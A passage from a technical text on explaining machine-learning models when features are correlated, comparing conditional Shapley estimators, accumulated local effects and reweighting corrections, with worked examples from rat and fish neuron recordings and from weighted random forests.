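Aas and colleagues proposed several ways to fill in the missing features. One is to assume that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, so that a formula gives the distribution of the missing features from the known ones. Another is to keep each feature's observed distribution and assume a normal shape only for how the features depend on each other, which statisticians call a Gaussian copula. Their "empirical" method assumes no particular shape. It takes the missing values from training inputs and gives more weight to inputs whose known features are close to those of the input being explained.

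The empirical method's bandwidth sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A small bandwidth makes the estimate noisy because it rests on a few close inputs, while a large one makes it biased because it includes inputs that don't match well. As the bandwidth grows without limit, all inputs get equal weight and the method becomes marginal attribution. Anyone who widens the bandwidth to cope with scarce data therefore moves back towards the approach they were trying to avoid.

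Aas and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data whose true conditional values they could compute. The hardest test used ten skewed, heavy-tailed features, 2,000 training points in each of ten batches, and a boosted decision tree model. SHAP with independent sampling had a mean absolute error of 1.182. The normal assumption reduced this to 0.377 and the empirical method to 0.307. The empirical method worked well with up to about three known features but was less accurate than the normal and copula methods with more. Using the empirical method for small sets of known features and the normal assumption for larger sets gave the lowest error, 0.199.

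In a test with three normally distributed features and a linear model, independent sampling did worse than every alternative once the correlation exceeded only 0.05. But the "true" values in all these tests were conditional Shapley values, so a marginal method such as independent sampling was bound to miss them when features were correlated. The tests show which estimator best approximates conditional Shapley values, but not whether those are the right values to estimate.

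The choice of method can reverse an explanation. In a model of mortgage default with 28 features, Aas and colleagues put correlated features into twelve groups and added up the scores in each group. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their combined method lowered it most under independent sampling.

### Estimators that learn the missing values

Frye and colleagues trained neural networks to do the estimating. Their more accurate method was a surrogate, a second network that receives only some of the features and is trained to predict the original model's output. This works because the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the conditional expectation. On the drug data, where exact matching was possible, the surrogate's error was 0.0441, close to the lowest achievable value of 0.0436, compared with 0.0634 for marginal sampling.

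Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, replaced the surrogate with TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a new table as context and makes predictions without further training, so a user can run it separately for every set of known features. Their simulation used 1,000 training points with eight normally distributed features, and a function with curved effects and interactions. Correlations between neighbouring features ranged from 0 to 0.9.

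The methods that used a separate regression for each set of features became more accurate as the correlation between features grew, probably because the known features then predict the missing ones better. TabPFN was the most accurate of these. Methods that assumed a normal or similar distribution were even more accurate, but the data matched their assumption. When Olsen and Christensen drew the features from a different distribution, those methods became notably less accurate.

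They also used five real datasets, four of which appear in the table. The error is the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the estimated value of each set of features. It cannot reach zero because a partial input doesn't determine the prediction. Errors can be compared only within a row. The TabPFN column gives the best of its versions, run separately for each set of features.

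| Dataset | Features | Average correlation | Marginal sampling | TabPFN | Separate random forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (continuous features) | 7 | 0.89 | 8.679 | 1.135 | 1.239 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.125 | 0.143 |
| Wine | 11 | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.129 | 0.071 |
| Adult | 14 | 0.06 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.027 |

Marginal sampling had by far the largest error on the abalone data, whose features are measurements of the same shellfish and so nearly duplicate each other. As in the simulations, error here means distance from the conditional target. On the wine data, TabPFN's error was much closer to that of marginal sampling than to that of the random forests, although the paper describes TabPFN as slightly worse than tree-based methods on the last two datasets. Olsen and Christensen attribute the gap to the model they were explaining, a random forest whose predictions change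 in jumps, and recommend an estimator that resembles the model.

Following that advice makes the explanation depend on a second model, the estimator, so a reader cannot easily tell whether an odd score comes from the network or from the estimator.

Computation is another limit. The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, from 128 for seven features to 16,384 for 14. On the Adult data, the slower version of TabPFN took almost three days to explain 162 predictions. Sampling the sets rather than evaluating all of them would help, but explaining a network with thousands of inputs would still require an estimator that works for any set of them.

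### Very strong correlation

Even when scores are accurate on average, a researcher may not know how far to trust any one of them. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* adds confidence intervals to the conditional scores. Its method fits a Gaussian copula to one part of the data to estimate the dependence between features, then computes the scores on another part. With five independent features and 500 data points, the 95% intervals contained the true importance in 91% to 96% of simulated datasets.

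The intervals did much worse when two features were strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, they contained the truth only 73% of the time for one feature and 68% for the other. More data made this worse. In further simulations at the same correlation, the intervals for the first feature contained the truth 76% of the time with 500 points, 62% with 1,000 and 46% with 2,000.

Between 500 and 2,000 points, the standard error that the method reported fell from 0.29 to 0.15, which narrowed the intervals, but the actual spread of the estimates across simulated datasets fell only from 0.51 to 0.46. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* describes the estimator as consistent because its average error shrank almost to zero. But consistency also requires the spread to shrink, and it was 0.46 at both 1,000 and 2,000 points. The simulations therefore don't show that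 more data would eventually fix the problem.

The paper compares having two nearly identical features to weak overlap in medical statistics, where almost every patient of a given kind receives the same treatment. To estimate what the second feature adds once the first is known, the conditional method needs cases where one is high and the other low, and the data contain almost none. Assuming the wrong shape of dependence also causes problems. When the simulated features were linked most tightly at low values, a pattern that a Gaussian copula cannot represent, the intervals for the two linked features contained the true value 80% and 88% of the time.

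The paper recommends giving one score to the whole group of correlated features when correlations are about 0.9 or higher. It suggests the same for tables with more than a few hundred columns, where fitting the dependence between every pair takes a lot of computation. Grouping gives a more stable number but doesn't show which variable in the group matters.

### Accumulated local effects

There is a way to stay near the data without estimating what accompanies each set of features. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects as a replacement for partial dependence, and Apley and Zhu (2020) published the method in a statistics journal under the same title. For a single feature, it works as follows:

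1. Split the feature's range into bins.
2. Take each input in a bin and run the network on it twice, with the feature at the bin's lower edge and then at its upper edge. Leave the other features alone and record the change in output.
3. Average these changes within each bin, dividing by the number of inputs there.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest bin to the value of interest.

In symbols, if bin *k* runs from $z_{k-1}$ to $z_k$ and contains $n_k$ inputs, the effect of feature *j* up to the end of bin *K* is

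$$A_j(z_K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{bin }k}\Bigl[f\bigl(x_i\text{ with feature }j\text{ set to }z_k\bigr)-f\bigl(x_i\text{ with feature }j\text{ set to }z_{k-1}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Software usually shifts the finished curve so that its average is zero.

Suppose two features are nearly equal in every input and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A network outputs their sum, except that it adds 100 whenever they differ by more than 0.5, which never happens in the data. Partial dependence sets the first feature to 0 in every input, including those whose second feature is close to 1, and gets an average output of about 50.5. The average is about 1 when the first feature is set to 0.5, and about 51.5 when it is set to 1. With ten bins, accumulated local effects never move the first feature by more than 0.1, which is too little to trigger the extra 100. The resulting curve rises by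 0.1 per bin, or 1 over the whole range, which matches how the network responds to the first feature on its actual inputs.

The method uses only inputs from the relevant part of the data, as conditional attribution does. It also changes one feature and holds the rest fixed, as marginal attribution does, so a feature that the network does not use gets a flat line. It does not help with the running example, because a feature with two values has only one bin, which covers its whole range. The method then makes the same queries as partial dependence, including those at (0,1).

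Thinly filled bins are a weak point. *DALE* (2022), which uses the network's slope at each input in place of the difference between bin edges, gives the variance of a bin's average as

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2}{n_k}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the effects within the bin. If the effects have a standard deviation of 2, the average over 400 inputs has a standard error of 0.1, and the average over 4 inputs has one of 1. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) shows that the errors of different bins are uncorrelated, so their variances add up along the curve. With nine bins of 400 inputs and one of 4, the end of the curve has a standard error of about 1.04, almost all of it from the one thin bin. Every point above that bin inherits its error, however much data there is further up. If a bin is empty, the average doesn't exist.

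Wider bins contain more inputs, but they move the feature farther from its real values and can hide a bend in the network's response. *RHALE* (2023) sets the bin edges automatically to balance these errors and requires a minimum number of inputs in each bin. This makes the estimate more robust, but bins in sparse regions have to be wide, so the curve shows little detail there.

The curve can also be hard to interpret when features interact. Suppose a network multiplies two nearly equal features. The first feature's effect is small in the low bins, where the second feature is also low, and large in the high bins. Adding up these effects gives a curve of about *x*²/2, which rises by 0.5 from one end to the other. But raising the first feature from 0 to 1 would raise the output by 0.9 for an input whose second feature is 0.9, and by only 0.1 for one whose second feature is 0.1. Each piece of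 the curve is right for the inputs in its bin, but the whole curve doesn't describe any single input. The curve also gives no score for an individual prediction, so it can replace partial dependence but not Shapley values.

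## The case for correcting the sampling

Marginal attribution uses invented inputs to remove the correlation between features, while conditional attribution keeps the correlation and divides the credit among the correlated features. Researchers can also keep the inputs as they are and reweight them, as a pollster who has interviewed too many pensioners gives each pensioner's answer less weight. When reweighting makes correlated variables independent, a feature the network ignores gets a flat curve, as it does with partial dependence, but researchers don't have to run the network on invented inputs.

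Neuroscientists who record from freely moving animals use such corrections because they have little choice. In a rat's brain, neurons called place cells fire when the rat is in a particular part of its enclosure, and head-direction cells fire when it faces a particular way. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers record its spikes while the rat wanders looking for food. The rat decides where to go and which way to face, so researchers can't change its position while keeping its direction fixed, as an analyst can by overwriting one column of a table.

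The basic correction is to divide by time. In *Boundary coding in the rat subiculum*, Stewart, Jeewajee and colleagues (2014) split the floor of an enclosure into squares about 3 centimetres wide and divided the number of spikes in each square by the time the rat spent there. If a neuron always fires five times a second and the rat spends 60 seconds in one corner and 6 in another, the raw counts are 300 and 30, but the rate is 5 spikes a second in both. Normalising by coverage in this way works well when the only problem is that some values are rare.

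Dividing a neuron's spike count by the time the rat spent facing each way doesn't correct for rare combinations of position and direction. Stewart and colleagues note that sampling is often most uneven at the edges of an enclosure, which a rat can approach only from certain directions. Suppose a place cell fires only beside the north wall, and the rat nearly always faces north when it is there. The neuron will still have a higher rate for north than for south after this correction, because the rat was beside the wall for a larger share of the time it faced north than of the time it faced south.

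The running example has the same structure. Each of the 1,000 inputs corresponds to one second of recording, the first feature to the rat's position, the second to its direction, and the output to the number of spikes. The neuron ignores direction, but it averages 0.2 spikes per second in one direction and 0.8 in the other.

A simple check is to calculate the direction curve that the neuron's response to position would produce by itself. *Environment geometry alters subiculum boundary vector cell receptive fields in adulthood* (2024) does this under the name "distributive hypothesis". It assumes that the neuron has no preferred direction, takes its mean rate at each place, and calculates the expected rate for each direction from the places where the rat faced that way. In the running example, the rates at the two positions are 0 and 1. While facing one way, the rat spent 400 seconds at the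 first position and 100 at the second, so the expected rate for that direction is 0.2. For the other direction it is 0.8. These match the observed rates, so position explains the whole direction curve. Direction does not explain the response to position, because if only direction mattered, the rates at the two positions would be 0.32 and 0.68, not 0 and 1.

This check attributes to position everything that position could explain. A neuron that responds only to direction also fires more in places where the rat tends to face the neuron's preferred direction, so the check attributes part of its directional response to position. Researchers have to estimate both effects together to avoid favouring either variable.

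### Estimating two factors in turn

Burgess, Cacucci and colleagues (2005), in *Characterizing multiple independent behavioral correlates of cell firing in freely moving animals*, model the expected number of spikes as a product:

$$\mathbb{E}[n_{ij}]=p_i\,d_j\,t_{ij}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of spikes while the rat was at position *i* facing direction *j*, and $t_{ij}$ is the time it spent at that position and direction. The method sets the unknown position factors $p_i$ and direction factors $d_j$ to the values that make the recorded spikes most likely.

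We can derive the fitting procedure by treating the spike counts as Poisson, the standard distribution for events that happen at random at a given rate. Leaving out terms that don't depend on the factors, the log-likelihood is

$$\sum_{i,j}\bigl[n_{ij}\log(p_i d_j)-p_i d_j t_{ij}\bigr]$$

At the maximum, its derivative with respect to each $p_i$ is zero, which means that $\sum_j n_{ij}/p_i=\sum_j d_j t_{ij}$. The same step for each $d_j$ gives a matching equation, and rearranging the two gives

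$$p_i=\frac{\sum_j n_{ij}}{\sum_j d_j\,t_{ij}},\qquad d_j=\frac{\sum_i n_{ij}}{\sum_i p_i\,t_{ij}}$$

Each formula depends on the other factor, so the procedure starts with a guess for one of them and updates the two in turn until they stop changing. If the starting guess sets every direction factor to 1, the first step computes $p_i$ as spikes divided by time, which is the same as normalising by coverage. The later steps correct the time at each position for the directions the rat faced there.

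One round is enough for the running example. The neuron fired 100 times in the 100 seconds of (1,0), 400 times in the 400 seconds of (1,1), and never at the first position. Starting with both direction factors at 1, the position factors are

$$p_0=\frac{0}{400+100}=0,\qquad p_1=\frac{100+400}{100+400}=1$$

and the new direction factors are

$$d_0=\frac{0+100}{0\cdot400+1\cdot100}=1,\qquad d_1=\frac{0+400}{0\cdot100+1\cdot400}=1$$

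The direction curve is flat, and further rounds change nothing. The starting point doesn't matter here. If we estimate direction first, with both position factors at 1, we get the misleading 0.2 and 0.8. The position factors then become 0 and about 1.47, and the next update gives both directions 0.68, so the curve is flat again. Its height is arbitrary, because doubling one set of factors and halving the other leaves every prediction the same.

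Recordings are noisy, so a fitted curve is never perfectly flat, and researchers need to know how much unevenness to expect by chance. *Directional Tuning of Phase Precession Properties in the Hippocampus* (2022) fits the product model to place cells and then shifts the spike times by a random amount along the rat's path, 200 times for each place field. It counts a field as directional only if the curve from the real data is more sharply tuned than 95% of the curves from the shifted data.

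The size of the bins matters too. Measures of information tend to depend on the number of bins, so when Stewart and colleagues compared how much information 46 neurons carried about position and about direction, they used 60 direction bins and enlarged the floor squares to as much as 18.5 centimetres, which left about 60 squares. *Convergence of location, direction, and theta in the rat anteroventral thalamic nucleus* (2023) used the code from Burgess and colleagues with 60 direction bins and 64 position bins, partly so that neither variable had more influence on the solution. The procedure failed to converge for one neuron.

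### When the variables interact

A product can represent some neurons that respond to both variables. If a neuron fires only when the rat is in the north of the box and facing north, a product describes it exactly, with the factors for all other positions and directions set to 0. It can't represent other combinations of effects.

The earlier function returned 0, −3, 5 and 2. Since a firing rate cannot be negative, we add 3 to each output, which gives 3, 0, 8 and 5 for the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The product model detects the second feature's effect, which grouping hid, and estimates that the output halves when that feature rises from 0 to 1. But its fitted outputs are 2.67, 1.33, 9.33 and 4.67, so the estimated drop is 1.33 when the first feature is 0 and 4.67 when it is 1. The true drop is 3 in both cases. The model gets the sizes of the effects wrong because the effects add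 and it can only multiply them. The size of its error also depends on coverage. With 250 inputs of each kind, the model would divide the output by 2.2 rather than 2 when the second feature rises.

The model fails completely for a function that returns 1 when the two features are equal and 0 when they differ. Both fitted curves are flat, so the model predicts 0.8 everywhere.

Some neurons behave a little like this function. LaChance, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation*, recorded neurons that fire when the centre of the box is at a particular angle to the rat's head, such as on its left. The centre is on the rat's left when it faces east beside the south wall or west beside the north wall. Such a neuron's preferred direction therefore reverses from one side of the box to the other, so a single direction curve for the whole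 box would be close to flat.

Researchers who suspect such a response can replace the two variables with the one that matters, but only if they have thought of it. *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation* (2022) measured the rat's head direction relative to each of 986 points in and around a maze, to find the point that best explained each neuron's firing. Uneven sampling affects these relative directions too, so the study corrected for it using the directions the rat had faced on each of the maze's 61 platforms.

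### Discarding data until coverage is equal

Resampling to equal coverage avoids assuming that effects multiply. The researcher randomly discards inputs from the more common combinations until every combination has as many as the rarest one. In the running example, this leaves 100 inputs for each combination, and the mean output is 0.5 for both values of the second feature.

LaChance and colleagues used resampling to test whether neurons treated a rewarded place differently from the rest of the box. Four rats had learned to visit an unmarked 15 by 15 centimetre zone to release food at random places in the box, and they spent much more time there than in equivalent zones elsewhere. In 128 neurons that responded to both the bearing of a place and head direction, tuning to bearing appeared significantly weaker in the goal zone. When the researchers resampled the data to match the time spent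 across the box, the difference disappeared. Neurons in a second brain region showed no bias towards the goal before or after resampling.

Balancing can discard most of the data. It removes 600 of the 1,000 inputs in the running example, and would remove 980 if the mixed combinations had only 5 inputs each. Waterbirds, whose smallest group has 56 images, would shrink from 4,795 training images to 224. With more variables, the rarest combination soon has one example or none, and a combination with no examples can't be balanced against the others.

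A researcher can repeat rare examples instead of discarding common ones. This loses no data, but the copies add no information, and an analysis that counts them as separate observations will seem more precise than it is.

### Inverse-probability weights

Weighting keeps every input and changes how much it counts. Fröhlich and colleagues take their weights from causal inference, where statisticians use them to compare patients whose doctors did not choose treatments at random. The feature under study plays the part of the treatment, and the remaining features are the possible confounders. For feature *p*, an input *x* gets the weight

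$$w(x)=\frac{P(X_p=x_p)}{P(X_p=x_p\mid X_{-p}=x_{-p})}$$

where $X_{-p}$ stands for all the other features. The numerator is how common the feature's value is overall, and the denominator is how common it is among inputs with the same other features. An input whose value is surprising given the rest of its features gets a weight above 1.

These weights make the feature independent of the others. The probability of an input is the probability of its other features times the probability of $x_p$ given those features. When we multiply by the weight, the conditional probability cancels:

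$$w(x)\,P(X=x)=\frac{P(x_p)}{P(x_p\mid x_{-p})}\;P(x_p\mid x_{-p})\,P(x_{-p})=P(x_p)\,P(x_{-p})$$

The result is the joint distribution of two independent quantities. The table shows the weights for the second feature in the running example.

| First feature, second feature | Inputs | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 400 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 250 |
| 0, 1 | 100 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 | 250 |
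| 1, 0 | 100 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 | 250 |
| 1, 1 | 400 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 250 |

The weighted mean output is 0.5 for both values of the second feature. Fröhlich and colleagues call this weighted mean the marginal effect function, which is the same quantity as partial dependence. The best argument for correcting the sampling is probably that it gives this quantity from outputs the network has already produced on real inputs, whereas partial dependence requires running the network on hybrids. The correction therefore also works for a rat's brain, or any other system that nobody can run on chosen inputs.

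Unlike the product model, the weights don't require the effects to combine in a particular way. The next table gives the mean output at the two values of the second feature, or, for the product model, the change in its factor.

| Outputs for (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | Grouping | Product model | Weights | True effect of the second feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.8 | No change | 0.5, 0.5 | None |
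| 3, 0, 8, 5 | 4, 4 | Halves | 5.5, 2.5 | Always −3 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.8, 0.8 | No change | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 or +1, depending on the first |

The weights recover the drop of 3 exactly, but they still give a flat curve in the last row because the two opposite effects cancel in the average. Fröhlich and colleagues point out that this cancellation happens even when the features are independent, so correlation is not the cause.

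Weighting also wastes less data than discarding does. Suppose the output in the running example also had random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The plain mean over the 500 inputs with a second feature of 1 would have a standard error of 0.045, but it estimates the wrong number. The standard error would be 0.056 with the weights and 0.071 after resampling to equal coverage.

In practice nobody knows the probabilities, so researchers estimate them. For a feature with a few distinct values, Fröhlich and colleagues train a classifier to predict the feature from the others and use the probability it gives to the value that occurred. For a continuous feature, they fit a regression and assume its errors are normally distributed. They also cap the largest weights so that a few rare inputs can't dominate, but this capping leaves some of the correlation in place.

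Earlier researchers in "stable learning", which aims at models that keep working when the data change, mostly looked for a single set of weights that makes all the features independent of one another. With many correlated features, such weights are hard to estimate and often take too much computation. Fröhlich and colleagues instead compute a different set for each feature, to make only that feature independent of the rest. They therefore call the method local sample weighting. The other features stay correlated among themselves, as they do in marginal attribution.

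### Weighted splits in a random forest

Fröhlich and colleagues use the weights during training, so they change the model as well as its explanation. A decision tree grows by repeatedly splitting the data. At each step, the standard algorithm tries several features and thresholds and picks the split that most reduces the squared error. These reductions also make up the forest's importance scores.

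In the running example, let the label equal the first feature. Before any split, the variance of the label is 0.25. Splitting on the first feature reduces it to 0, and splitting on the second reduces it to 0.16. The second feature therefore looks useful, and a tree that didn't happen to consider the first feature at that point would split on the second.

At each node of the tree, the modified algorithm computes a new set of weights for each feature it considers, using only the data that reached that node. With the weights for the second feature, both sides of the split have a mean label of 0.5, so the split does not reduce the error. Because each feature has its own weights, the error before the split can differ between features, so the algorithm compares the reductions as fractions of that error.

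The case for correcting the sampling rests on examples like the forest that ranked three irrelevant features above the two that made up the target. To test whether weighting helps, Fröhlich and colleagues simulated data with a similar problem. The first two features had a correlation of 0.4 with each other and 0.8 with a third. The fourth, fifth and sixth had correlations of 0.9 with one another, and the rest were independent. They used seven target functions, between 10 and 100 features, and either 500 or 5,000 data points, with 250 simulated datasets for each setting.

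They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every feature that affects the target ranks above every feature that does not. The table gives this score for a standard forest and then for a weighted one, with 100 features and little noise.

| Target | Continuous, 500 points | Continuous, 5,000 points | Discrete, 500 points | Discrete, 5,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
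| First + second | 0.417 → 0.547 | 0.417 → 0.656 | 0.417 → 0.417 | 0.417 → 0.999 |
| First + second + fourth | 0.513 → 0.659 | 0.514 → 0.714 | 0.485 → 0.510 | 0.514 → 0.961 |
| 1 if first and second are both at least 0 | 0.629 → 0.959 | 0.881 → 1.000 | 0.571 → 0.797 | 0.702 → 1.000 |
| The same, plus 1 if the fourth is at least 0 | 0.734 → 0.958 | 0.919 → 1.000 | 0.696 → 0.797 | 0.797 → 1.000 |

If we join the points of the curve with straight lines, 0.417 is exactly the score of a ranking that puts one irrelevant feature first and the two real ones next. The standard forest seems to have ranked the irrelevant third feature first almost every time, and ten times more data made no difference. As in the earlier forest example, that feature tracks the sum of the first two more closely than either of them does.

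Weighting solved this problem almost completely for discrete features with 5,000 points, but had no effect with 500. It helped only partly with continuous features, even though the simulated features were normally distributed and linearly related, which suits the way the researchers estimated the weights. The cap on the weights may be the reason, because the first two features together explain 91% of the variance of the third. Inputs in which the third departs from what the other two predict are therefore rare and would need very large weights.

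For the other three targets, the real features were uncorrelated with each other. Both forests ranked the features almost perfectly there, so weighting could barely improve the rankings.

The weighted forests predicted new data from the same source about as well as the standard ones, with the share of variance explained at most 0.018 lower in any setting. They often did much better on new data in which all the features were independent. For the sum of the first two features, with 5,000 continuous data points, the weighted forest explained 0.668 of the variance, compared with 0.445 for the standard forest. This suggests that the standard forest depended on the third feature, as its importance scores indicated, and that its predictions suffered once that feature no longer tracked the other two.

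The weighted forest is therefore a different model. Someone who wants to learn which variables produced the target can train it and use its scores. But those scores don't help a bank explain a refusal by the forest it already uses.

### Weighted mini-batches in a neural network

A neural network learns in small steps, each based on a mini-batch of examples that the training program normally draws at random. Fröhlich and colleagues change how it draws them:

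1. Measure how sensitive the network's output currently is to each feature, using the average size of the gradient.
2. Pick one feature at random, with a higher chance for features to which the output is more sensitive.
3. Estimate the weights that make this feature independent of the others.
4. Draw the mini-batch with probabilities proportional to those weights, and update the network as usual.

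A feature that the network has begun to rely on will come up often in step 2. The network then trains on many examples in which that feature is separated from the features it usually occurs with. If the feature was only a proxy for another one, it should predict badly on these examples, and the updates should reduce its influence.

The test used a convolutional network with about four million parameters and 50,000 simulated data points, 10,000 of them for testing. The data had 1,000 discrete features in correlated blocks of five, and seven of the features determined the target. The noise had the same variance as the signal, so even a perfect model could explain only half of the target's variance. Fröhlich and colleagues repeated each simulation 100 times.

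The standard network's precision-recall scores were 1.000 and 0.999 for two targets in which the features' effects added up, and 0.970 for one in which the features interacted. Weighting raised the last of these to 0.983. Because the standard scores left little room for improvement, the researchers also measured the gap between the lowest-scoring real feature and the highest-scoring irrelevant one, with all feature scores scaled from 0 to 1. Weighting widened the gap from 0.193 to 0.213 and from 0.293 to 0.313 for the additive targets, and from 0.009 to 0.064 for the interacting one.

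These gains are small next to those for the forests, and the predictions did not improve consistently. On data with independent features, where weighting ought to help most, the explained variance rose from 0.128 to 0.138 for the interacting target but fell from 0.409 to 0.399 and from 0.106 to 0.068 for the two additive targets. Fröhlich and colleagues did not tune the network or its training for either method, which they suggest may explain part of the decline.

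## When dividing by coverage creates bias

Dividing by coverage can remove a bias, leave it in place or create one, depending on how the variables occur together. The table shows results for the network that outputs the first feature and ignores the second, run on three sets of 1,000 inputs. The correct curve for the second feature is therefore flat in every row.

| Inputs at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | Total output when the second feature is 0 and 1 | Number of inputs | Mean output |
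|---|---|---|---|
| 855, 45, 95, 5 | 95 and 5 | 950 and 50 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| 400, 100, 100, 400 | 100 and 400 | 500 and 500 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| 700, 100, 100, 100 | 100 and 100 | 800 and 200 | 0.125 and 0.5 |

In the top row, the totals differ by a factor of 19 only because the second feature is rarely 1, and dividing gives the right answer. The middle row, the running example, has 500 inputs on each side, so dividing scales both totals equally and the fourfold gap stays. In the bottom row, the totals happen to be equal, and dividing creates a fourfold gap between them.

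We cannot predict whether dividing by coverage will help from how uneven the second feature is. The feature equals 1 in only 5% of the inputs in the top row, where dividing works, and in 20% in the bottom row, where dividing does harm. Raw totals are no more reliable, because they were right in the bottom row only by coincidence.

### Correcting for one variable only

We can see what goes wrong by writing out the average. Let *f*(*a*, *b*) be the network's output when the first feature is *a* and the second is *b*. Grouping the inputs by the second feature and dividing by the number in each group gives

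$$\text{mean at }b=\sum_a f(a,b)\,P(a\mid b)$$

where *P*(*a* | *b*) is the share of inputs with first feature *a* among those with second feature *b*. The division has dealt with how common *b* is, so *P*(*b*) does not appear. It has done nothing about *P*(*a* | *b*). In the running example,

$$\text{mean at }0=0\cdot0.8+1\cdot0.2=0.2,\qquad \text{mean at }1=0\cdot0.2+1\cdot0.8=0.8$$

Fröhlich and colleagues call this curve the marginal association function. The marginal effect function, which is what partial dependence and inverse-probability weights aim at, uses the overall share *P*(*a*) instead. The error from correcting for one variable only is the difference between them:

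$$\text{error at }b=\sum_a f(a,b)\,\bigl[P(a\mid b)-P(a)\bigr]$$

For the running example it is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 at one end and 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 at the other.

Apart from accidental cancellation, this error is zero in two cases. If the variables are independent, *P*(*a* | *b*) equals *P*(*a*) and every bracket is zero, however rare some of the values are. The top row of the table is an example, because the first feature equals 1 in 10% of the inputs in both groups (95 of 950 and 5 of 50). The error is also zero if the output does not depend on *a*. Then *f* comes out of the sum, and the brackets add up to zero because each set of shares adds up to 1. So dividing by the coverage of one variable is safe if nothing else affects the output, or if whatever else affects it is independent of that variable.

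*Decision and navigation in mouse parietal cortex* describes a neuron that could easily have been mistaken for one that signals choice. Mice travelled along a corridor and chose left or right, and the neuron fired mostly on runs that ended with a choice to the right. When the researchers plotted its activity against the animal's position and heading, it responded when the mouse was about 60 centimetres into the corridor and heading about 20 degrees to the right. Mice reached that position and heading mostly on runs that ended on the right, but the neuron also fired on the occasional leftward run when they did. The neuron would still have appeared to signal choice if the researchers had divided its activity by the number of runs ending on each side.

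One remedy is to divide by the joint coverage of both variables. In the running example, this gives the right output for each of the four cells, and we can then average over the first feature using any weights we choose. But six variables with ten bins each make a million cells, and most will contain few or no examples.

### Thin bins and wide bins

As with accumulated local effects, thin bins give noisy averages: one over 4 examples has ten times the standard error of one over 400.

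This noise is as likely to push an average down as up, but it still misleads because people look for peaks. Suppose the true response is 0.5 in every bin, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. With ten bins of 400 examples, the highest average will typically be about 0.58. With ten bins of 4 examples, it will be about 1.27, so a flat curve seems to have a peak at two and a half times its real height. When a curve has both kinds of bin, the highest point will usually be in a bin with few examples.

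Spike counts behave the same way. If a neuron fires once a second on average wherever the animal is, there is an 18% chance of at least one spike in a square where the animal spent only 0.2 seconds, and a single spike there gives an estimated rate of 5 per second. Cohen, Vinepinsky and colleagues (2023), in *Boundary vector cells in the goldfish central telencephalon encode spatial information*, recorded from goldfish swimming freely in a tank and discarded any square where the fish had spent less than 2 seconds. With that cutoff, a single stray spike could add at most 0.5 per second to an unsmoothed rate.

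Measures of information also come out too high. A common one for neurons is spatial information, in bits per spike:

$$I=\sum_i p_i\,\frac{r_i}{\bar r}\log_2\frac{r_i}{\bar r}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of time in bin *i*, $r_i$ is the firing rate there and $\bar r$ is the overall rate. A neuron with the same rate everywhere should score zero. In a real recording the estimated rates differ by chance, and any difference raises the score. If we expand the logarithm for small differences, the expected score of a flat neuron with *B* bins and *N* spikes is roughly

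$$\frac{B-1}{2N\ln 2}$$

With 500 spikes, this bias is 0.09 for 60 bins and 0.28 for 196 bins. Cohen and colleagues' tank was 70 centimetres wide and 70 high, so a 5-centimetre grid would divide it into 196 bins. Their minimum for calling a neuron spatial was 0.1, which is less than the bias for that many bins. Because the bias grows with the number of bins, Stewart and colleagues matched the number of bins before comparing position with direction.

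The formula does not depend on how the time is divided between the bins, because a bin with little time has a noisier rate but a smaller $p_i$, and the two effects cancel. Uneven coverage therefore inflates peaks much more than it inflates spatial information, which is biased mainly by having too many bins for the number of spikes.

Wider bins or smoothing reduce the noise but introduce a bias of their own. Cohen and colleagues smoothed the map of spikes and the map of time spent separately, with a filter whose standard deviation was 20 centimetres, and then divided one by the other. If $t_k$ is the time in square *k* and $K_{ik}$ is the filter's weight for square *k* when estimating square *i*, the result is

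$$\tilde r_i=\frac{\sum_k K_{ik}\,t_k\,r_k}{\sum_k K_{ik}\,t_k}$$

Dividing smoothed spike counts by smoothed time gives an average of the neighbouring rates, weighted by the time spent in each square. Suppose a fish spends 400 seconds in one square, where a neuron fires once a second, and 4 seconds in the next, where it fires five times a second. If the filter treats the two squares alike, both get an estimate of (400 + 20)/404 = 1.04 spikes per second, the same as if they were a single bin. The estimate for the rarely visited square is now precise, but almost five times too low. This error matters little when testing whether a neuron responds to position at all, but it matters a lot when measuring how strongly the neuron responds in places the animal avoids.

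### The price of weights

Inverse-probability weights remove the error that comes from correcting for one variable only, because they bring *P*(*a* | *b*) back to *P*(*a*). They do it by counting rare combinations many times over, and the averages then depend on fewer examples. Kish's formula, which comes from survey sampling and which Fröhlich and colleagues use to keep their weights under control, measures the loss:

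$$s=\frac{\bigl(\sum_n w_n\bigr)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

The result is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision. In the running example, 800 inputs have a weight of 0.625 and 200 have a weight of 2.5, so

$$s=\frac{1000^2}{800\cdot0.625^2+200\cdot2.5^2}=\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}562.5}=640$$

or 64% of the sample. For two balanced binary features with correlation *r*, the share works out as 1 − *r*². A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19%.

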